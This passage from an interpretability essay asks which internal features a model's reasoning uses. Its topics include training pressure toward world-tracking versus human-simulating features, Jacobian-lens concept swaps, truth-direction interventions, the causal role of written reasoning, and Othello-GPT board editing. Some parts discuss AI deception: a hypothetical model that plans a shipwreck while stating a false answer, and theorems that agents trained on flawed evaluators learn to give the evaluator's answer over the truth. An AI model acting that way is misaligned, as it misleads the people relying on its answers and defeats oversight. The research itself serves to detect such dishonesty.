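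Experimenters try to close this gap by changing a feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this as evidence for a world model can be circular. Expecting sensible behaviour after such a change assumes that the agent is competent under interventions, and an agent with that competence must already have a causal model of its world. The experiment avoids this circularity if it can fail, for instance if the model could start choosing routes at random. But such a failure is hard to interpret, because the feature may be the right one and the planner may just handle the altered activations badly.

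Training may also do little to make a model read a world-tracking state, even if it has one. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no tasks in which the true answer determines the reward. A process that reads the human-simulation feature gets 950 right and fails on the 50 where human opinion is wrong. A process that reads a world-tracking state gets 990 right, and its 10 failures are among those 50. The two processes give the same answer on 960 tasks, so only the other 40 reward the model for reading the world-tracking state, an average of one in each batch of 25.

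Let g be the share of cases in which the network uses the world-tracking state and not the human-simulation feature. Its expected success rate is

S = 0.95 + 0.04g

so going from never using the state to always using it adds four percentage points. Learning to use human opinion in the first place was worth 45 points, compared with guessing. If training controls g through a parameter θ, with g = σ(θ) and σ again the logistic function, the pressure on θ is

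dS/dθ = 0.04 × g(1 − g)

At g = 0.01 this is about 0.0004, so the pressure is very weak when the network hardly ever uses the state, which is when the pressure is most needed. It may also disappear completely: if reading the state interfered with other computations and made the model fail 40 more tasks in 1,000, training would favor neither process.

We could replace some of the tasks with ones beyond human knowledge, on which human opinion is right half the time and the world-tracking state is right 90% of the time.

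| Share of tasks beyond human knowledge | Right using human opinion | Right using the world-tracking state | Gain per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 990 | 40 |
| 10% | 905 | 981 | 76 |
| 50% | 725 | 945 | 220 |
| 100% | 500 | 900 | 400 |

If 10% of the tasks are beyond human knowledge, the pressure nearly doubles, and if all of them are, it is ten times as large. In this simple set-up, with the same learning rate, the time g takes to rise from 0.01 to 0.99 is inversely proportional to the gain. The change therefore takes ten times as long with a gain of 40 as with a gain of 400, but it still happens if training continues long enough and the gain from reading the state exceeds the penalty for reading it.

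If people instead grade the original 1,000 tasks by their own opinions, the process that reads the human-simulation feature scores 1,000 and the world-tracking process scores 960. Training then pushes the model away from its world-tracking state as strongly as it pushed the model towards that state before.

Success in general is therefore poor evidence that a model reads such a state, since the model in the example could get 95% of the tasks right without reading one. The evidence has to come from the 40 tasks on which human opinion fails, so the third premise should cover only successes on disagreement items.

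### Uses for a picture of other people

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because people are part of the world that a model has to deal with. A tutor needs to know what a pupil wrongly believes, and a share trader needs to know what other investors expect, even if they are mistaken. In such tasks, a human-simulation feature affects which lessons the model gives or which trades it makes, and these are not judgments about whether something is true.

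The model's picture of its listener can also affect its reasoning about a subject that has nothing to do with people. Before the model tells a ship's pilot about the sandbank, it may represent that the pilot trusts the charts. This could lead it to start with the soundings, check them twice and add a calculation it would otherwise leave out. The steps of its reasoning would then depend on its picture of the pilot, even if the route did not.

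*Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* gives a deeper reason to expect such overlap. It compares an honest model with a human-predicting one that has the same knowledge of the world, including people, and differs only in how it extracts an answer from that knowledge. The honest model has to translate between the world model and ordinary language. The human-predicting model can skip this translation because its knowledge of people already includes how they use words. For illustration, the essay assigns a trillion bits to the shared world model, 10,000 to honest translation and 1,000 to predicting the human answer. A simplicity prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit needed to specify it, so the 9,000-bit saving enormously favours the human-predicting model. But on this picture the simulated human is part of the world model, so any computation that deals with people may use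 it, not just the production of statements.

A narrower premise avoids these objections. When nobody's beliefs affect a task's outcome, as in finding a route through a bay, successful processes should not follow the human-simulation feature on items where it disagrees with the world-model feature. Human opinion can help with such a task only as evidence about the facts. If it is the best evidence the model has, the two features should already agree. If the model has better evidence to the contrary, a process that still follows human opinion will fail. This argument assumes that the model acts on its best evidence, but a model might instead accept a chart of the bay as a premise for the task without believing it.

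A deceptive model shows both why the argument is attractive and why the original fourth premise fails. Suppose a model's goal is to wreck the ship. It has to use the fact that the eastern channel is blocked to choose that channel, and the fact that the pilot trusts the charts to predict that the pilot will go along with the plan. Its stated answer, "the eastern channel is clear", matches the human-simulation feature, but its plan still depends on the world-model feature as well as the human-simulation feature.

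The experimenter also needs to know the model's goal to interpret the result. If the feature for "the eastern channel is clear" changes from false to true, a model whose goal is to save time should start recommending the eastern channel, while one whose goal is to cause a wreck should stop recommending it. Both responses are appropriate to the new content. An experimenter who assumed that the second model was trying to help would conclude that the change had damaged it, or that the feature had the opposite meaning.

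### Accurate beliefs behind dishonest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines these ideas exactly. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs of random variables joined by arrows that show causal influence. Some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its rewards. A variable is observable to an agent if the agent has direct access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise. In one example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. If nobody has measured sunshine, it is latent for both the system and its developers, but the system may still infer it from the other measurements.

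An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time may be honest but not truthful when they are wrong. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally however its environment changes. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a robustly capable weather reporter whose reward depends on the real weather stops trusting it.

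Friedl and colleagues first prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are sufficiently capable and have enough information to identify the true value. Robust capability requires an accurate model of the environment. With enough information, such a model puts most of its probability on the truth, so an agent that reports its best guess also reports the truth. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise them.

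The paper's next theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so its best policy on such questions is to give the evaluator's answer. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human. Purely random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent cannot predict them and may still do best by giving its honest guess.

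The proof depends on the agent having accurate beliefs. Because its best guess is right and its answer is wrong, the answer is dishonest and not merely mistaken.

A third theorem shows that perfect feedback is not enough either. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the goal of giving the most probable answer and the goal of giving the evaluator's answer produce the same optimal behaviour throughout training. In another of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The agent may learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's labels, and these differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. A training method that does not favour one capable agent over another may produce either.

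These results support the claim that successful agents track the world, but they provide much less evidence about which processes use the information. Most of the analysis concerns a single decision, the agent's answer, so nothing else in the diagram uses the beliefs. The theorems about accurate beliefs also assume that the answer affects only the reward, and they hold for almost all such diagrams, not all of them. The agent and its developers must also describe the world with the same variables. The impossibility result covers training methods that choose among agents by their behaviour. Evidence from inside the network might distinguish two agents that behave identically in training, and Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work. Finding out which features a model's tasks depend on is one way to look for that evidence.

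### One feature for many tasks

Even if the restricted premises hold, they show only that successful processes use something that tracks the world. The conclusion also assumes that what they use is one of the candidate features and is the same across tasks.

Burns questioned the first assumption himself. He worried that a future language model might have superhuman beliefs without connecting them to language. He compared it to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind whose superhuman concepts are not tied to any sentences. The model that plans ships' routes might be similar. Its planner could use a number for the depth of the eastern channel without ever using a feature that marks the sentence "the eastern channel is clear" as true or false. Every truth direction would then fail the test, even though the model tracked the world accurately.

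*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* explains why a world model does not automatically connect to sentences. It treats the meaning of a question as a function that takes a person's probabilities over possible states of the world and returns an answer. For the question "Is there a cat in the room?", the function might return "there was until recently, but it probably left just now". These states are defined by the human's model of the world. An AI system may divide the world up differently, in which case the function cannot be applied directly to its internal states.

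Burns thought that a language model would probably make the connection anyway. Suppose its prompt lists several questions too hard for any human, each with the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers. To do that, it has to detect that the answers so far are true, so representing the truth of sentences that no human could check would help it predict. He put the chance that the idea would hold in the relevant sense at about 75–80%, but most of that probability depended on developers being able to prompt or train the model to represent such truths if it did not by default. His argument is more convincing for language models than for MuZero, since much of what a language model learns about a task comes from sentences, some of which are false.

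The other assumption, that different tasks use the same feature, may also be false. Christiano and colleagues analyse a predictor with a single probabilistic model of the world, but they expect real systems to be messier, with simple heuristics and perhaps different models for different situations. A language model also writes as many different speakers, so a feature might play the role of belief with one kind of prompt and not with another. Ying and colleagues found truth directions at every level of generality, which is consistent with different tasks using different features, but their finding doesn't show which directions the model uses for its tasks.

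In a patchwork, changing any one feature would affect some tasks but not others. If six of a tester's ten tasks depended on one feature and four on another, it would be a mistake to treat the more widely used feature as the model's view of the world, because a different selection of tasks could have reversed the result.

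## Multi-step reasoning as a consumer

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The model writes nothing before its answer and gives no verdict on whether anything is true. If replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6", the effect can't have come through a written verdict. Such questions are therefore a good place to look for a downstream consumer other than a stated verdict on truth.

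The difficulty is finding the vector that stands for "spider" when the word is nowhere in the text.

### The Jacobian lens

One way to find it is to measure what a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026), is based on this idea.

A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t spreads through the later layers and shifts the final-layer activations at that token and the tokens after it. For each such token t′, the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the shift in the i-th number of the final-layer activation per unit of change in the j-th number of h. Multiplying this matrix by a small change to h gives the approximate shift in the final-layer activation at t′.

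A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects what the model is doing in that prompt. In the question about legs, for instance, strengthening "spider" would make "8" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over pairs of earlier and later tokens in a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Few of these prompts involve legs, so the link from "spider" to "8" should mostly average out. The average then reflects the model's general tendency to output "spider", immediately or later, when its activation moves in a certain direction.

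A model scores each possible next token w by taking the dot product of its final activation (after rescaling) with a fixed vector u_w. Working back through the average Jacobian gives a lens vector for that token at layer ℓ:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Of all the directions in that layer, v_w is the one that raises the average score of w fastest. To read an activation, the experimenter compares it with every lens vector and lists the tokens that score highest. In roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they give the next word. In between, they often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer.

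There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space is narrower. It contains only the sums

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

in which no coefficient is negative and k is small, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest sum of this kind, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. That small share says little about its importance, because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians may explain arbitrarily little of the variance, or arbitrarily much.

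The same analysis shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. The lens may therefore miss a feature that later layers use differently in every task. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the measured effect comes from nearby tokens and a few special positions, and proposes building the lens from only these positions.

To exchange two concepts, the experimenter puts their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and works out how much of each the activation contains. These amounts are the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for vectors that are not at right angles. The new activation is

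h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. For example, let v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). Since h equals 3 × v_spider + 1 × v_ant + (0, 0, 5), its coordinates are (3, 1). Exchanging them gives 1 × v_spider + 3 × v_ant + (0, 0, 5) = (2.8, 2.4, 5). "Ant" is now the stronger of the two concepts, and the third number has not moved.

### From spider to ant

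On the question about legs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" and "ant" at every token changes the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this swap on 50 prompts that each require one unspoken intermediate fact. They picked the replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

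This result could also arise if the lens vector for "ant" contained a little of "6", because exchanging the animals would then also insert the answer. To check, the researchers exchanged the vectors for the answers themselves and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the animal vectors worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

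A couplet gives different evidence against a hidden answer. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model plans to end the next line with "fight" and writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." When researchers replace the planned concept "fight" with "light", the line ends with "morning light" instead. The first word to change is "morning", which comes before the planned rhyme and isn't the inserted concept. Some later computation must have used "light" to choose the word before it.

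The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To build a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, they averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each probe into its J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 prompts, they swapped one part at a time.

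| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows the remainder's direct effect, measured in the same way as when the stated answer was fixed. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which may then affect the answer. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values removed most of the remainder's effect, so the second step in these questions reads mainly from the J-space.

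The J-space holds words the model is poised to say, and the researchers found that it also controls what the model reports about its own thoughts. If truth features work the same way, one feature may serve both the verdict and the reasoning. The reasoning test would then pick the same candidate as the usual test, and would not separate a feature that drives reports from the features that reasoning uses.

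The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the swaps of unspoken concepts among the most convincing evidence in the paper. His commentary, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited and published, considers a rival explanation in which no second step takes place. A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might combine a general sense of Frenchness with a general "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris directly. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. They did not in Anthropic's results, but they did on some of the prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen. The depth check therefore needs repeating for each new model and set of prompts.

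Nanda's main criticism is that each lens vector is a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses, and that the noise matters more for interventions than for reading. Removing a noisy vector removes only part of the concept, and steering harder to compensate also adds more error. The method can also find only concepts that fit in a single token. Nanda regards it as clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. A failed swap may therefore have changed the wrong direction, so it is weak evidence that the next step doesn't read the concept.

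### One concept, many questions

A feature might be used in only one kind of calculation. To test for wider use, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap under different questions. In one example, they replaced "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, main language or continent, depending on the question, as expected.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind and 12 pairs of concepts for each question, making 192 trials. The answer followed the new concept in 76 trials (40%), or in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

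Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. For numbers, the model may calculate outside the J-space, or it may represent small integers along directions that don't match the lens vectors for the number words. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A failed experiment on a truth direction would leave the same uncertainty, so it helps to measure how strongly a feature is present before changing it.

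In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026), Huang and Wang tried the method on models that take both images and text, and found a clear case in which a swap changed the stated answer but not the reasoning. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and exchanged the lens vectors for "Canada" and "Australia". The model then named the country as Australia, but when asked for the country's capital under the same swap, it still answered Ottawa. If they had asked only for the country, the swap would have looked like a complete success.

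The model's answer about the capital did change when they used more directions. For each country, they chose the lens vectors that together best reconstructed what was distinctive about the model's activations. They then copied the whole component along these vectors from a run on the Australian flag, and the answer became Canberra. Across a set of flags, five well-chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer about a capital. About eight directions per country, based only on forms and translations of the country's name, redirected fewer than half.

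The later step evidently uses more information about a country than its name. But the better sets may also carry information about more than the country. Canada's includes "maple", and although Huang and Wang left out the names of the capitals, a component copied from a real run could still contain information that correlates with a capital. With 25 directions, changing Ireland to Tunisia redirected only four of six answers, including the capital and the currency code, but not the internet domain or the telephone code. In a longer chain, changing Denmark to Jamaica should have changed the code of the capital's airport from CPH to KIN, but the model answered SIN, which is not the code for either capital. By the standard of content-appropriate change, this counts as damage.

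Huang and Wang's last tests show that a feature can drive a conclusion that doesn't depend on it. They ran the model on a plain grey image, which left it unable to name the right capital, and then restored only the country's component from the run on the flag. With 35 directions, this recovered about 85% of the correct answers. When they instead replaced the component in the flag run with the one from the grey image, most of the correct answers survived. The component was both enough to restore the answer and needed to keep it in only 15% of cases. The model presumably had the same information elsewhere in its activations. Across nine models from three families, the larger models depended less on the component than the smaller ones. Experimenters who want to know what a model's reasoning depends on should therefore remove features as well as exchange them.

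### Changing a truth value instead of a concept

These swaps all change what the model's reasoning is about, but not whether the model treats a claim as true. Carrying content is different from marking it as true, which suggests that a model could do all these tasks without a truth feature.

A matching experiment on truth would need a conclusion that depends on whether some claim is true. For example, the prompt might be: "Ben says that Chicago is in Canada. If Ben is right, the parcel goes on the red shelf, and otherwise on the blue shelf. The parcel goes on the". A competent model answers "blue", and the unspoken step is the truth value of Ben's claim. The experimenter then shifts the activations at the end of the claim along a truth direction, from false to true, and the answer should become "red".

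The experimenter has to leave the activations over the city's name unchanged. Replacing Chicago with Toronto would also send the parcel to the red shelf, but it would show only that the model reads the content of the claim. The experimenter should also reverse the colours in half of the prompts, so that a direction that simply favours the word "red" fails. To compare rival features, Ben could make a claim that most people wrongly believe. The human-simulation feature would then be "true" and the world-model feature "false", and the experimenter could change either one and see whether the parcel moves.

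No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest is *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). Its prompts contain a school science question, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, followed by premises such as "The statement 'New York is located in the northern hemisphere' is correct", and then a proposed answer. The researchers pushed the premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, and measured the proposed answer's position along the same direction. Answers that followed from the premises lost probability, and answers that contradicted them gained it. Both changes were as expected, but the largest was about ten percentage points.

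The result is good evidence that a value placed on one sentence affects the value of another sentence that depends on it. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the researchers measured the effect with a probe along the direction they had just altered and did not check whether the model then chose a different month. A truth direction could pass this test even if its value on one sentence affected only its value on other sentences and nothing else in the model used it.

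The researchers shifted the activations at the word "correct" and at the full stop after it, so the direction may represent what the text asserts, and the shift may not have changed the model's own assessment of New York's position. Another of their results makes this a serious possibility. When they compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the one with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that this training makes a model more inclined to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise judge them false.

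The probes also reacted to text that should have made no difference. For probes trained on answers without premises, random characters in place of a premise often moved the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A shift of ten points is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the shift that irrelevant premises cause.

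### Truth that the model has to compute

The shelf experiment also assumes that the model represents a truth value at the end of the claim, where an intervention can change it. The model probably does this for a simple fact about a city, but Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become much less reliable when the model must work out a claim's truth in several steps.

They made the problems harder without requiring new knowledge. One kind of statement says that exactly two cities on a list are in a given country. When the list has only two cities, the model can check each one without counting, and probes for truth worked almost perfectly. With five cities, a probe trained on five-city statements ranked true ones above false ones 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on two-city statements did so only 57% of the time on the five-city ones. Performance started to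 fall at three cities, where the model has to count.

Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes could classify sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" as true or false, and one trained on these sums also worked well on statements about cities. But true and false equations became harder to separate with a second operation, and harder still with a third. Even probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 65% on equations with three.

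This contrasts with what the Jacobian lens shows during arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and found the intermediate values in the order the calculation needs them. 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 about eight per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Replacing activations confirmed that these depths matter for the answer. So the intermediate results are present as content in a model that can do the sum. The comparison is imperfect because Poulis and colleagues used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which may be worse at arithmetic. They didn't relate the probes' scores to the models' own answers.

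They also looked for truth only along linear directions at the last token, so they could have missed the truth of a computed claim if the model stored it at another token or in a more complicated form. The harder statements were longer, which could account for part of the decline. Still, if shifting a truth direction in the middle of a long calculation has no effect, the direction may not have represented truth there. It would be safer to start with claims that the model can judge by recall, and to confirm with a probe that the direction separates the true ones from the false ones before shifting it.

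### Steps on the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can reread earlier steps, which they can't do on the two-hop questions. Gurnee and colleagues saw a sign of this when they ablated the J-space. Performance on school maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps.

If changing a truth feature makes the model write a different step, its conclusion may change only because it then reads that step. Similarly, a choice between a footbridge and a ferry may depend only on a written verdict.

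Forcing the model to write its original step in every run, then comparing the conclusions, is only a partial remedy because it controls the words but not the activations. The activations at those words may still carry the altered value, and the model uses them to compute later tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured how much these activations matter when the words stay the same in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*.

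Their tasks use invented words so that a model can't know the answers from its training. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and answering the question requires chaining two to six of them. The model writes the result of each step and then its answer. For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would lead to a different invented word, ran the model on the changed prompt, and saved its activations where it wrote that word. They then gave the model the original prompt and written steps, which still contained the old word, inserted the saved activations at the matching place, and let the model finish. They counted a success only if the model gave the final answer implied by the new word.

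In Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of cases when they inserted the activations at layer 8 of 36. Inserting the same activations at another place chosen at random produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases, and inserting them after the model had given its answer never did. The more common test, which changes the written word instead, succeeded in 88.2%. On the same set of steps, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the activation test. The gap between the two success rates was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for chains of two steps and under 7 for chains of six.

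So even when the words are held fixed, an intervention can still strongly affect the conclusion through the activations at the written steps. To block this route, an experimenter would also have to record those activations in a run without the intervention and insert them into the run with it. Any remaining effect would have reached the conclusion through other tokens. This could block too much, since a model may use the same positions for reasoning that it doesn't write down.

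One weakness of the 76.9% figure is that replacing the activations at a word in early layers is nearly the same as replacing the word itself, and the effect was gone by layer 20. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also used its written steps less, with a success rate that fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains.

Other tasks give a very different picture of the same model. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at all the written reasoning with activations from a run without any, and measured how much less probable the answer became. They compared this drop, D, with the drop D₀ from replacing the same number of other tokens:

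index = (D − D₀) / (D + D₀)

counting negative values, and cases where both drops are tiny, as 0. On everyday questions that need some inference, the average index for Qwen3-4B was 0.0000. The lookup tasks can't be done from memory, whereas a model may already know the answer to an everyday question before it writes a word, which probably explains part of the difference. On school maths problems, too, the index tended to be higher where the calculation was longer. The two studies also measure different things, one a switch to a predicted answer and the other a loss of probability.

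Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found an index near zero on almost all the questions they tried from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. These are disagreement items, the cases needed to test rival truth features. The written reasoning may have had little influence on the answers, but a low index doesn't prove that. An early layer could have moved the useful information from the reasoning to other tokens, in which case replacing the original activations in a later layer would have no effect.

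A model may use some steps in a piece of reasoning and ignore others. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the numbers in one step at a time and measured how much the probability of the final answer moved, both with the earlier steps intact and with errors in them. They then averaged the sizes of the two effects. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a set of competition maths problems had an average effect of 0.005 or less. In some low-effect steps, a model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the earlier steps contained errors and the check was correct, but the model ignored it and gave the wrong answer.

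Zhao and colleagues then computed the difference in activations between steps that affected the answer and steps that didn't. Adding this difference to a step's activations could make a model follow an error it had been ignoring, and subtracting it could make the model ignore an error it had been following. If an experimenter changes the truth value of a written claim and the model's conclusion stays the same, they should therefore edit the text to check whether the model was using the claim at all.

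## Predictions of what comes next as a consumer

A model writes its own reasoning, but an observation comes from outside: the next line of a log, the next frame of a video, an opponent's next move. In the vault example, this puts the two main candidate features on opposite sides of the forecast. As the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out, a human simulator needs the observations, while a direct translator needs intermediate results that come causally before them. So changing a world-model feature should change the predicted footage, and changing a human-simulation feature should leave it alone. (This holds only for observations that nobody's opinion affects.)

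### Editing the board inside a game model

The clearest case is a model that makes no statements. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. Othello-GPT learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its developers never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

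In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square so that some of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly record who owns which square.

When a row of four squares is "mine, theirs, theirs, empty" for the player about to move, the fourth square is a legal move because a disc there would trap the two discs in the middle. If an experimenter edits the third square from "theirs" to "mine", a disc on the fourth square would trap nothing along this row, so the model should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal.

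The researchers first trained a probe to read the state of every square from the activations at an intermediate layer. They then changed the activations so that the probe read a slightly different board, and ran the remaining layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. The model hadn't stated an answer, so the change can't have reached the prediction through one. Prediction is therefore a downstream consumer of the board features.

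According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the original nonlinear probes reached accuracies of 0.88 to 0.98 on artificially generated games, while linear probes reached only 0.76 to 0.79. But a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so it might have worked out the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe trained to make that distinction reads the board well, and simple vector arithmetic along the probe's directions controls which moves the model predicts. Searching only for black and white would have found a weak linear feature where there was a strong one, and a search for truth directions could go wrong in the same way.

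Even an accurate probe may succeed partly through easy guesses. *How High Is 0.6?* estimates how much of the board one can guess from who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips, and attributes only the remaining accuracy to tracking flips. The evidence for an internal board is again strongest in the relative coding. The model's move predictions also support an internal board. It predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%). A player who has no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the model has to infer that the same player is moving twice. It still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass.

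*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the mechanism in two steps: the model updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they also learned the board's layout and represented it in very similar ways.

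According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), recent evidence suggests that the model's representation of the Othello board is fragile, especially when two positions allow the same next moves. For example, the rows "mine, theirs, theirs, empty" and "mine, mine, theirs, empty" both make the fourth square legal. Confusing them would not worsen the model's prediction of the next move, so training on that prediction does not directly teach the model to distinguish them. The model still partly does so, because a square that is irrelevant now may matter several moves later, and the circuits that track squares when they matter also run when they don't.

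A chess model can predict legal moves in most positions and still represent the board inaccurately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models trained on lists of chess moves by having adversaries play against them. Starting from 1,000 different ten-move openings, each adversary tried to steer the game to a position where the model would predict an illegal move. Against most of the models, at least one adversary succeeded nearly every time. Yet even the models trained on the smaller datasets predicted legal moves in about 95% to 97% of ordinary test positions.

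These results are compatible with the editing experiments, because a model's predictions can depend on an internal board even if that board is wrong in unusual positions. But the results do affect the choice of test cases. If a square makes no difference to the next move, the experimenter can't detect its influence in that prediction and would have to let the game continue and look at later ones. Even the same kind of prediction may not always depend on the same features. *Emergent Linear Representations* found hints that the model uses several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

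Othello-GPT can't settle the choice between candidate truth features in a language model, because its training data contains no opinions about the board for it to represent alongside the board itself. Its features also represent content without marking any claim as true. The closest thing to a truth mark is in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which trained linear probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also identify whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, it trapped no disc, or it was out of turn. These probe results don't show whether the model's later predictions use this information.

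### One passage, several tasks

An experimenter can ask a language model for a report, an inference and a continuation of the same text, make the same intervention each time, and compare the results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two such experiments, both using the Jacobian lens to swap one concept for another.

The first experiment used eight prose passages that never name their language. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switches languages. In the example below, they swapped "Spanish" and "French". The second experiment used eleven passages divided into lines. The model had to state a line's length in characters, give the first letter of that number, or continue the passage, which requires starting a new line at about the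 right column. The swap replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
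| State the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue with correct line breaks | Breaks near the right column | Breaks in the same place |

Across the eight passages, the reported language and the answers inferred from it followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuations and judgements about switching hardly changed. The reported counts also followed the swap reliably, though not perfectly (the count of 46 became 65 instead of 66), but the line breaks did not move.

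The two experiments differ in what the J-space contained. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all four tasks, so it was present during the continuation but made no difference to it. The character count was almost absent when the model only had to break lines. It appeared when the model had to state the number, and most often when it had to use the number to find a letter. The count was evidently available to the network in every task, since the line breaks came in the right place. *J-Space* (2026), an outside commentary, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using one fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

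This is good evidence that the continuation doesn't need the J-space representation, but it doesn't identify what the continuation uses instead. In the language experiment, the researchers made the swap only over the question's tokens, so the model could still take its language from the passage. In the other experiment, they made the swap at every token, but the J-space contained almost no count to swap while the model was only breaking lines. They would still need to find the representation the continuation does use, and show that changing it switches the continuation from Spanish to French while the reported language stays the same.

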